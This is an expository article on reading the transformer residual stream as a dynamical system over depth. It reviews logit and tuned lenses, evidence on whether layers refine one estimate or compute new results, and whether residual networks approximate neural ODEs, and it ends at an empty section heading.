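# The transformer residual stream as a dynamical system over depth

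## What does it mean to treat a transformer's layers as time steps?

A transformer is a neural network built as a stack of layers, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters the first layer as a list of vectors, one for each small piece of text. Each layer changes the vectors somewhat, and after the final layer the model uses the last vector in the list to predict what comes next. Some researchers treat the number of layers passed as time and the vector as a position. They then ask the usual questions of dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how states change according to a rule, such as how fast the vector moves, whether it comes to rest, and whether a small change to it dies out or grows.

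### The residual stream and its update

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words such as "ing". The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

After the embedding, the layers only add to each token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer adds to the stream through two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its attention heads takes a weighted average over the current token and the earlier ones, then adds a transformed version of that average to the current token's stream. The weights are larger where a projection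 of the current token's vector matches a projection of the other token's vector. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately.

Layer normalization shifts and rescales the stream vector to zero mean and unit variance before it enters either block (some newer models skip the shift). In the usual arrangement, pre-LayerNorm, this affects only the copy that enters the block, so the norm of the stream vector itself can grow from layer to layer.

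Put together, one layer does this:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual-stream vector after $l$ layers, and $f_l$ is everything the next layer's attention and MLP blocks add to it. The function $f$ has a subscript because each layer has its own weights.

The formula doesn't show that, because of attention, the update for one token also depends on the vectors of the tokens before it. A single token's vector is therefore not enough to compute its own next value. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) takes the state to be all the tokens' vectors together, and compares the tokens to particles and attention to the force between them. For a text of 16 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, that state has 65,536 numbers. The path of one token is a projection of the path of the full state.

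### Depth, training and generation

Treating a transformer's layers as time steps means treating the residual stream as the state, the layer as the update rule, and depth, the number of layers applied so far, as discrete time. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) describes a growing line of work that takes this approach. A trajectory is the sequence of vectors at one token position from the first layer to the last. The number of vectors depends on where the stream is recorded. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) record it in Llama 3.1 8B before each attention block and each MLP block, which gives 64 snapshots from 32 layers.

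A language model also evolves in two other senses, and the vocabulary of dynamics fits those as well. Farid speaks of three clocks.

| Kind of time | What changes | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The residual-stream vectors, with text and weights held fixed | A layer adds its update |
| Training | The weights | The optimizer adjusts the weights to lower the prediction error on a batch of text |
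| Generation | The text so far | The model picks a token, appends it and runs the whole stack again |

Layers, generation steps and training updates form nested time scales. Each generation step includes a complete pass through the layers, and training changes the rule that both the layers and the generation steps follow.

Confusing a path across layers with a path across generated tokens leads to mistakes. For example, a model that repeats one phrase forever has something like an attractor in generation, but this is no evidence that its vectors approach anything across the layers. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls the path across layers vertical and the path across tokens horizontal. It reports that language models show hallmarks of chaos, but its evidence from diverging, recurring and fractal trajectories is all horizontal. Its vertical analysis examines only which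 parts of a layer enlarge a small disturbance and which reduce it, so the title does not describe a finding about depth.

### Fixed points, attractors and a rule that changes

A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. For a residual layer, this means $f_l(h) = 0$, so the layer adds nothing to the state. An attractor is a state or set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay near as the steps continue indefinitely.

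The Jacobian says what happens to small disturbances. It is the matrix of derivatives $J_l = \partial h_{l+1} / \partial h_l$, and multiplying a small change in a layer's input by it gives, to a good approximation, the change in the output. For the residual update it equals the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of $f_l$, so a layer that adds a constant vector passes every disturbance on exactly as it came. If one and the same rule acts again and again, and all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian at a fixed point are below one in size, small disturbances around that point die out. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it preserves; complex eigenvalues describe scaling combined with rotation.)

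A dynamical system is autonomous if its update rule is the same at every step, and non-autonomous otherwise. An ordinary transformer is non-autonomous over depth because each layer has different weights, as Jaca and colleagues note. The exception is the looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times.

A single number is enough to show the difference. Let $h$ start at 0 and move halfway towards a target $a$ at every step:

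$$h_{l+1} = h_l + 0.5\,(a - h_l)$$

With $a = 1$ throughout, the values are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and $h$ approaches 1. That value is a fixed point, and it is also an attractor because $h$ approaches it from any starting value.

If the target instead alternates between 1 and -1, the same rule gives 0.5, -0.25, 0.375, -0.3125, and $h$ never settles. It ends up alternating between values close to 1/3 and -1/3. Each step is still as stable as before, with a Jacobian of 0.5. A second run that starts at 1 instead of 0 goes through 1, 0, 0.5, so the gap between the runs shrinks from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. $h$ keeps moving because the fixed point of each step is its target, which alternates between 1 and -1.

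Contraction at every layer therefore makes differences between starting points fade, but in a non-autonomous system it does not guarantee that the state settles, so anyone claiming that it does must show it separately. The alternating target is a simple case because it repeats every two steps, while a stack of 32 different layers need not repeat at all.

Transformers also have few layers to treat as time steps. Farid puts the number in language models at between 6 and about 100, and concludes that concepts defined by long-run behavior, such as attractors, must be replaced with finite-time versions. Even in the well-behaved example with the constant target, an eighth of the original distance remains after three steps. Farid also lists fifteen concepts from nonlinear dynamics, and for six of them, including periodic orbits and phase transitions, he found no study on depth.

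### Reading a prediction from the middle of the stack

A vector of 4,096 numbers means little to a human reader. One remedy is to ask what the model would predict if it stopped early. After the last layer, a transformer normalizes the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which dates from work on GPT-2 in 2020, applies the same operation to an intermediate layer:

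$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_l]\,W_U$$

The final output is the same expression with all the later updates added to $h_l$ inside the brackets, so using the logit lens is equivalent to setting those updates to zero. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and the directions that encode a given feature may drift with depth. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token itself rather than a plausible next token.

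Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Belrose and colleagues find the correction by freezing the model and adjusting $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final-layer distribution. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They train the lens to match the model's final prediction rather than the correct next token, so that training doesn't push the lens to learn facts about language that the model lacks.

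Both lenses give only a partial view of the state. For example, doubling the length of $h_l$ does not change the logit-lens prediction, because the normalization removes length. The prediction can therefore stay the same while the state changes.

Circuit analysis instead explains a behaviour by the particular attention heads, MLP units or features that cause it and the connections between them. An induction head, for example, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small attention-only models with at least two layers. Circuit analysis treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer writes there stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. The equation is the same as in the dynamical reading, but circuit analysis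 traces which component wrote what and which later component uses it, while the dynamical reading is concerned with how the sum changes across layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) grant that circuit methods have been productive at identifying what components represent, but consider it an open question how later layers amplify, compress or redirect a disturbance.

### Why the reading appeals, and what it can claim

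The approach is attractive partly because it has worked on recurrent neural networks. These read a text one token at a time and apply the same weights at each step, so they have a genuine update rule over time. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained such networks to tell positive from negative text and found that their fixed points lay approximately along a line. The network's position on the line represents the evidence accumulated so far. This geometry generalizes to more categories. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the attractors for $N$ categories as a simplex of $N-1$ dimensions, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three.

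The other precedent comes from neuroscience. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of neurons in rats that had to judge whether more clicks came from the left or the right. From the recordings they inferred an update rule for a two-dimensional decision state, separating the effect of the clicks from the state's own dynamics. At first the clicks drove changes in the state, and later its own dynamics did. A version of the model restricted to three existing attractor hypotheses fitted the data less well than the unrestricted one, so the method could provide evidence against ideas the field already favoured. The method also predicted that clicks after the switch would no longer affect the rat's choice, and the rats' behaviour was consistent with this.

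Transformers do not inherit these successes automatically. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) concede that transformers lack the inherent dynamics in time that recurrent networks have. However, a residual layer's update looks just like a step of Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for a differential equation $dx/dt = f(x,t)$. Euler's method repeatedly replaces $x$ with $x + \Delta t \, f(x,t)$, which has the form of a residual layer when the step size $\Delta t$ is 1. Damirchi and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, call the two mathematically equivalent and infer that the layers can be analysed as a continuous trajectory. The algebraic match is exact, but it isn't enough to support that inference, because any sequence of vectors can be written as "previous vector plus a change".

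Researchers use similar language to make three kinds of claim, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The first describes the paths that vectors take through the layers, including how far they move per layer, how sharply they turn, and whether they spread out or draw together. Anyone with access to the model's activations can measure these things, and the measurements don't depend on any theory being true. The second is a theorem about what happens in the limit, as the steps become infinitely small or infinitely many. It applies to a trained model only to the extent that the model meets the theorem's assumptions. The third explains behaviour by claiming that the model gives a particular answer because its trajectory has a particular property. Such an explanation should predict what happens when someone changes the trajectory.

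The toy rule shows why describing a path does not explain it. Three layers that ignore their input and add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 would produce the same path of 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, so the two systems are indistinguishable on the undisturbed run. They differ when both start at 1 instead of 0. The toy rule stays at 1, which shrinks the disturbance from 1 to 0.125 by the last layer, while the fixed additions reach 1.875 and preserve the disturbance in full.

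Work on real models has met the same difficulty. Damirchi and colleagues found that measures of motion chosen in advance were not reliable across all models and datasets, although a classifier trained on the motion could tell valid from invalid reasoning. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) still uses the motion as a signal but argues that different computations can produce the same motion.

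## Do successive layers refine one estimate or compute new things?

The vector that a layer adds to the residual stream could correct an existing estimate, which researchers call iterative refinement. It could also be a new result that depends on an earlier layer's result, like the second step of a calculation, or a separate contribution that would be much the same whatever the layers just before it had added. Refinement best fits the view of the residual stream as a dynamical system, because repeated corrections to one estimate form a path toward a final estimate. Researchers first debated this question in image recognition, about residual networks (ResNets), whose blocks add to a running sum as transformer layers do.

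### The argument over image networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, reduced its performance to chance. Deleting one of the 54 blocks of a 110-layer ResNet made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that also shrink the image. Deleting 10 blocks raised the error from about 6% to around 20%, and deleting 20 made performance collapse. Shuffling the blocks also raised the error smoothly. The ResNet results conflict with the usual picture of deep image networks, in which each layer builds a new level of representation, from edges to shapes to objects, so deleting one should ruin everything above it.

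Veit and colleagues explain this by writing out the sum. For two blocks it is

$$h_2 = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1\big(h_0 + f_0(h_0)\big)$$

Information can pass through each block or around it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of these paths, whereas deleting a layer from VGG removes its only path. "Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" compares the paths to an ensemble of models that vote, because error rises smoothly as blocks are deleted, just as an ensemble's error does as models are removed. Nearly all of the training gradient comes through paths of 5 to 17 blocks. A network retrained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time did as well as the full model (5.96% error against 6.10%).

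The expansion is exact, but the paths form a committee only metaphorically, because $f_1$ acts on a sum, and a nonlinear function of a sum does not split into one part per path. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) provides better support for the idea that blocks contribute separately. Its 14-layer network, with ten residual functions side by side in each block, reached 6.42% error on CIFAR-10, while two 110-layer ResNets with the same number of parameters reached 6.61% and 6.37%. Long sequences of blocks were therefore unnecessary for this task, but the result doesn't establish how the 110-layer networks work, since the 14-layer network is built differently.

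For Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, the ensemble view left a question open: how can a layer still work when its input keeps changing? Their answer is that the input doesn't change in kind. A ResNet has a few stages, with projections between them that change the size of the representation. Within a stage, they propose, the first block makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the later blocks improve it. Removing a block then costs some accuracy but leaves the next block with input it can use. Formally, if $a_i^k$ is feature $i$ after block $k$ and $A_i$ is the value it is converging to, the estimate should be right on average over images:

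$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

Subtracting this condition for one block from the same condition for the next shows that the average update must be zero.

Greff and colleagues checked the condition in a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 validation images. The average error was close to zero in the first three of four stages, and its spread fell from block to block. This is weaker support than it looks, because nobody can observe $A_i$ directly. If the stage's own output stands in for it, the error after a block is the sum of the remaining updates with the sign reversed. Fewer updates remain after each block, so the spread would normally shrink even if the blocks added unrelated things.

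### Why training pushes updates down the loss gradient

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) made the idea of refinement more precise in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. They argue that each block moves the representation in a direction that lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the prediction error that training minimizes.

The derivation starts at the last of $n$ blocks, where $h_n = h_{n-1} + f_{n-1}(h_{n-1})$. If the update is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

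$$\mathcal{L}(h_n) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_{n-1}) + f_{n-1}(h_{n-1}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_{n-1})}{\partial h_{n-1}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(h_{n-1})$ is the loss if the classifier reads the representation one block early, as the logit lens does in a language model. But $h_{n-1}$ is itself $h_{n-2}$ plus a small update, so the same expansion applies again. Continuing down to block $i$ gives

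$$\mathcal{L}(h_n) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{n-1} f_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, which it can do by lowering $\mathcal{L}(h_i)$ or by making the dot products in the sum negative. A dot product is negative when the block's output points more than 90 degrees away from the gradient, so training pushes each block's output downhill on the loss. Without the correct label at test time, the network can't compute this gradient, so the blocks can only have learned updates that tend to point downhill. This differs from the claim that transformer layers run gradient descent on examples in the prompt.

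Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of ResNet. The cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative for all blocks, and more strongly negative for the upper ones. For the last block of ResNet-110 it was around -0.1. The representation there has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so -0.1 is well beyond chance. But a cosine of -0.1 also means that only about 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and the derivation doesn't explain the rest.

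Upper blocks also made small changes relative to the size of their input, as the Taylor expansion requires. The lowest blocks sometimes did not. In two custom networks without learned projections between stages, the first block's update was up to twice as long as its input, and deleting that block made performance collapse. In ResNet-110 and a wide ResNet, which have such projections, deleting any one block did not drastically reduce performance. The authors conclude that lower blocks can learn new representations while upper blocks mostly refine them.

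If a block refines an estimate, running it again should refine the estimate further. In one experiment, running the last block of ResNet-110 for 20 extra steps made the activations explode. Rescaling the block's output fixed this, and the extra steps then reduced the training loss from 0.0012 to 0.001, but the test loss rose. Accuracy improved from 43% to 53% on borderline test images, where a shift of less than 10% in probability would change the answer. There were about 51 of these images, so the gain was roughly five images.

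They also trained networks in which most blocks of a stage share one set of weights, which brings the stage closer to an autonomous system. Plain sharing made activations explode and hurt performance. With separate normalization for each step, a shared 110-layer network reached 6.62% error. An ordinary 38-layer network with about the same number of parameters reached 6.99%, and an ordinary 110-layer network reached 6.13%. Repeating shared blocks can therefore lower the error, but giving the blocks different weights lowers it further.

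### Deleting, swapping and repeating transformer layers

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error. They consider the original ResNet results strong evidence that adjacent layers encode similar representations.

In a later and broader study, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The models retained 72–95% of their top-1 prediction accuracy, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was catastrophic in some. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The researchers take this as a sign that some operations give much the same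 result in either order.

Because the damage was uneven, Lad and colleagues propose that inference passes through four stages. They also made supporting measurements on Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi models.

| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features such as a word's meaning in context | A linear classifier reads word meaning best from the middle layers, while the logit lens still gives an uncertain prediction |
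| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens multiply near the end |

On this account, a transformer computes new things early on and adjusts a prediction later, though the boundaries between stages are approximate, stages can overlap within a layer, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. In the same study, running each of five consecutive layers twice made the model's final predictions more confident when those layers were in the second half of the model. Repeats at 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark scores.

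Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, went further and rearranged whole stretches of middle layers, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. Skipping several middle layers reduced performance gradually, and running them in reverse or random order did less damage than skipping them. A layer can thus contribute something useful even when its input comes from a different layer than in training. But the middle layers aren't interchangeable, because replacing them with copies of the central one did by far the most damage and quickly reduced performance to random guessing. The copies pushed the stream away from the vectors that later layers had received in training.

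"Transformer Layers as Painters" also ran the middle layers in parallel, giving each the same input and averaging the outputs. Scores declined gradually on most benchmarks, but not on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. In one example, the altered model set up the problem correctly but computed 16.50 times 3 as 50.50. Feeding the average back through the same layers several times helped, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers run in parallel.

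Robustness depends heavily on the test, as *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) also shows. A model can keep most of its next-token predictions and still lose the ability to carry out a calculation. Deleting or inserting layers in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B reduced accuracy to zero on the math benchmark GSM8K and the programming benchmark HumanEval, so the study measured the importance of layers with multiple-choice questions only.

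### Do later layers build on earlier results?

Deleting a layer and checking the answer doesn't reveal which other layers needed it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten random GSM8K problems. They ran each prompt normally and then again without layer $s$, and compared what every later layer $l$ added in the two runs:

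$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } l = \frac{\lVert f_l(h_l) - f_l(\bar h_l) \rVert}{\lVert f_l(h_l) \rVert}$$

The bar marks the run without layer $s$. The measure is the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, so that a connection that rarely matters would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected the model's output about as much but changed later layers' updates little, so the late layers hardly depend on one another. Skipping a second-half layer only for the earlier tokens had almost no effect on the later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Late layers therefore seem to compute little that the model reuses for subsequent tokens.

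Other measurements also change at about this depth, near the middle of the network. Updates become smaller relative to the stream, and they switch from partly opposing it, which erases existing content, to partly aligning with it, which strengthens that content. Logit lens predictions also begin to approach the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network adjusts the probabilities of the current token and does not build new intermediate results.

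They then asked whether a model uses more of its layers on harder problems. If a model solves a problem step by step within one pass, each step that uses the previous result must happen in a later layer. To test for this, they replaced one token's stream at one layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed, which shows how far into its layers the model still uses that token. On a multi-step arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and the numbers for later steps did not stay in use longer than the others. The result for a two-hop factual question was less clear, but the second half of the model again contributed little.

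For a more systematic test they defined a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$ for later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of steps on MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts together. Each level had 20 examples. MQuAKE is the better test because a problem can be hard for people without needing more steps in sequence.

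This is consistent with the finding that reordering layers harms arithmetic, because Sun and colleagues rearranged layers on both sides of the midpoint, and Csordás and colleagues find that layers in the first half depend strongly on each other. Models may well combine intermediate results in the first half, using about the same number of layers however many steps the problem has.

The last main experiment compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. For each pair of layers, the authors trained a linear map to predict the large model's residual stream from the small model's. The predictions were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. The authors infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the maps could work best at matching depths even if the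 larger model also computes things they miss. The authors call for more tests because they compared only one pair of models.

Their results include exceptions. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem to work independently, and information from previous tokens comes together only from about layer 40. Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture allows this, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic had only a marginal effect. Depth also strongly predicts performance across 132 open base models, even with width taken into account.

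### How to tell refinement from independent additions

None of the deletion results proves refinement. The earlier toy rule, which moves $h$ halfway to 1 at each layer, and the fixed additions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 both take $h$ from 0 to 0.875. Without the first layer, the halfway rule ends at 0.75 and the fixed additions at 0.375. If the answer is "yes" whenever $h$ is above 0.3, both systems still answer "yes", so an accuracy test can't distinguish them.

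The cosine test also can't distinguish error correction from fixed additions. If the loss is the squared distance to 1, increasing $h$ lowers it as long as $h$ is below 1. The fixed additions all increase $h$, so they point along the negative gradient at every step without responding to any error.

The two systems differ in what the remaining layers do after a deletion. In the halfway system the last two layers add 0.75 in place of 0.375, which makes up three quarters of the missing 0.5. The fixed additions make up nothing. In a transformer, let $\delta$ be the update of the deleted layer and $\Delta$ the total change in all later updates. The recovered share is

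$$r = \frac{\Delta \cdot \delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

Independent additions give $r = 0$, and refinement gives a value between 0 and 1. If later layers depend on the deleted result to compute something new, $\Delta$ should be large in other directions. A careful test would also account for layer normalization, because deleting an update changes the length of the stream vector and so rescales what later layers receive.

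Csordás and colleagues measured the size of the change in each later update but not its direction. The small effects in the second half of the network are consistent with independent additions, but also with gentle refinement. If each layer closes 5% of the remaining distance to a target, deleting one layer changes each later update by only about 5%, but 40 later layers together recover 87% of what was lost. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work on self-repair, which found that later layers partly compensate for damage to earlier ones.

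Running layers in parallel could also distinguish halfway layers from fixed additions, provided that the experimenter sums their updates. Three halfway layers that all start from 0 would add 1.5 and overshoot the target, while the fixed additions would still reach 0.875. Sun and colleagues averaged the outputs instead, which prevents the overshoot. Averaging also shrinks each layer's contribution, but repeating the parallel step for several rounds restores it. They found that the best number of rounds was proportional to the number of parallel layers. With fixed additions the two numbers would be equal, so this finding is no evidence that layers respond to one another.

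The clearest evidence against a strict form of refinement comes from repeating layers. A layer that moves the stream towards a stable estimate should add less each time it is repeated. Instead, repeating the last block of ResNet-110 without rescaling, or the central layer of Llama 2 7B, drove the representation away from anything the rest of the network could use. Lad and colleagues did improve the output by repeating late layers, but this doesn't establish refinement, because adding the same fixed vector a second time would also make a prediction more confident.

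## Is a stack of residual layers a differential equation solved in steps?

If neighbouring layers made small and similar updates, the residual stream would move almost smoothly with depth, and a differential equation could describe its path. Weinan E proposed this reading of residual networks in 2017, as did Haber and Ruthotto. In 2018, Chen and colleagues introduced neural ordinary differential equations, or neural ODEs, in which a neural network gives the velocity of the state and a numerical solver computes the path. Whether an ordinary residual network approximates such an equation depends on the size of its updates and how much its weights change between layers.

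### The size of a step

When Euler's method follows a velocity $dx/dt = F(x,t)$ for one unit of time in $L$ equal steps, each step has size $1/L$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{L}\,F(x_k,\,k/L)$$

If $F = -x$ and $x$ starts at 1, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - 1/L$. The exact value is 0.368. Four steps give 0.316 and 32 steps give 0.362, so using eight times as many steps cuts the error to about a ninth.

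An ordinary residual layer has no factor $1/L$, so its step size is 1, which in this example takes $x$ to 0 in one step. Larger velocities make the mismatch worse. If $F = -3x$, each step multiplies $x$ by -2, so $x$ goes from 1 to -2, 4 and -8, while the exact solution decays towards 0.

For a single network, the factor $1/L$ is only a matter of notation, because any update $f_l$ can be written as $1/L$ times a velocity of $L f_l$. A claim about a limit concerns a family of ever deeper networks, whose updates must shrink like $1/L$ and whose weights must vary smoothly with depth. Smoothly means that layer $k$ has the weights $W(k/L)$ for one function $W$ with a bounded rate of change, so the weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most a constant divided by $L$. For blocks that are two-layer perceptrons with a smooth activation function, Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Implicit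 regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* that such a network's output is within $C/L$ of the differential equation's output, where $C$ does not depend on $L$.

Lu and colleagues brought the idea to transformers in 2019, treating the tokens as particles. *Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) credits them with recognizing that a transformer layer resembles Lie–Trotter splitting, a method for solving equations whose velocity is a sum of two parts. The method takes a step using one part (attention, in a transformer), then a step from the new position using the other (the MLP). Lu and colleagues used this resemblance to design MacaronNet, an architecture modeled on a better solver.

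### Why small steps are not enough

Suppose that layers alternate between adding $-h/L$ and $+h/L$. Every update still shrinks like $1/L$. Starting from 1, the state after 32 layers is 0.984, and deeper stacks end closer to 1. The path therefore converges to the solution of $dx/dt = 0$, although no layer has a velocity near zero. The velocity still flips between $-h$ and $+h$ from one layer to the next however deep the stack is, so the layers are not samples of one smooth field.

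Removing every second layer and doubling the updates of the rest amounts to solving the same equation with longer steps. This changes the result from 0.362 to 0.356 if all layers have the same sign, but from 0.984 to 0.356 in the alternating stack if the positive layers are removed.

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, turned this into an error bound. They take a network with a factor $1/L$ in each update and fill the gaps between its layers with a differentiable velocity field $F$. If $\Lambda$ limits how fast $F$ changes with $x$, then at every layer

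$$\lVert x_k - x(k/L) \rVert \le \frac{e^{\Lambda}-1}{2\Lambda}\cdot\frac{C_L}{L}, \qquad C_L = \max \left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}F \right\rVert$$

$C_L$ is the largest acceleration along the flow. For $F = -x$ and 32 steps, the bound is 0.027, and the actual error is 0.006. But if neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, $F$ must change by that amount within time $1/L$. Then $C_L$ grows like $L$ and cancels the $1/L$ in the bound.

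Their counterexample has weights that alternate between 1 and -1, and each layer adds the square of its weight divided by $L$. The network's state rises by exactly 1. In the equation from interpolating the weights, the weight passes through 0 between every two layers, so the state rises by only 1/3. The difference of 2/3 remains at any depth. A different equation, $dx/dt = 1$, fits this network perfectly, so the example rules out this interpolation but not every differential equation.

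### What trained residual networks do

Training determines the weights, so whether they vary smoothly from layer to layer is an empirical question. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (Cohen, Cont and colleagues, 2021) trained networks of many depths and measured how the weights changed as the number of layers grew. It found three patterns, none of which matched the assumptions behind neural ODEs.

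In fully connected networks with the smooth activation function tanh, the factor in front of each update shrank like $L^{-0.7}$. The weights inside the tanh shrank as well, like $L^{-0.2}$ or $L^{-0.3}$ depending on the dataset. After rescaling, the weights did vary smoothly with depth. However, because they shrink, the tanh receives smaller and smaller inputs, and for small inputs $\tanh(z)$ is nearly $z$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the limit is then a linear equation,

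$$\frac{dH}{dt} = A_t H + b_t$$

in which the activation function no longer appears. The theorem assumes that the two exponents add up to 1, that the hidden states do not blow up, and that the activation function has a slope of 1 at zero and a bounded third derivative.

In networks with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and therefore has a kink, the weights instead combined a smooth trend with noise that jumped from layer to layer. When Cohen and colleagues removed the noise from networks trained on synthetic data, the training loss rose about tenfold, so the networks depended on it. Noise of this kind can survive in the limit. If 10,000 layers each add 1/10,000 with a random sign, the sum is typically around 0.01, but if each adds 1/100, it is typically around 1. Updates of order $1/\sqrt{L}$ can therefore lead to a stochastic differential equation, whose paths are jagged at every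 scale. The randomness is in the weights, so a trained network still gives the same path every time it receives the same input. The proof requires a smooth activation function, so it covers smoothed versions of ReLU but leaves the extension to ReLU itself open.

Convolutional networks with 8 to 121 residual blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, had neither limit, and their largest weights hardly shrank with depth. These networks are the closest to those used in practice, but 8 to 121 blocks is a short range for estimating a limit. The fully connected networks reached 10,321 layers.

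Two theorems describe when training keeps weights smooth. Sander and colleagues consider layers that only multiply the state by a matrix, and replace gradient descent with gradient flow, the idealized version with infinitely small steps. If the initial loss and weights are small and neighbouring matrices initially differ by at most a constant over $L$, such a bound holds throughout training, and the network approaches a neural ODE at a rate of $1/L$. Weights that start close together stay close because neighbouring layers receive nearly the same gradient.

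Marion and colleagues extend this to nonlinear layers for any fixed training time, assuming a factor of $1/L$, a smooth activation function, smooth initialization and capped gradients. Their upper bound on the difference between neighbouring layers grows exponentially with training time, though in their experiments the difference grew much more slowly. For unlimited training, they assume small target values and a network wider than a constant times the number of training examples, which is far wider than any language model.

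Both theorems start from smooth weights, whereas the usual practice is to draw each layer's initial weights independently. Marion and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, with the factor $1/L$ in every network:

| Activation | Initial weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU (smooth) | Same in all layers | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU (smooth) | Independent | 85.7% | No |
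| ReLU | Same in all layers | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

Smoothness was judged by eye from plots of individual weights. Even so, training at best preserved smoothness, and the three networks without it were more accurate than those with it.

*Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) raises the same obstacle for transformers. It argues that when the initial weights are independent, two layers can be arbitrarily close in depth and still have unrelated weights, so no model of finite width can be the continuous limit. It therefore takes both width and depth to infinity. Other theory assumes small steps from the start. For example, *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) multiplies each layer's update by a step size that shrinks as the number of layers grows.

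### Evidence from trained transformers

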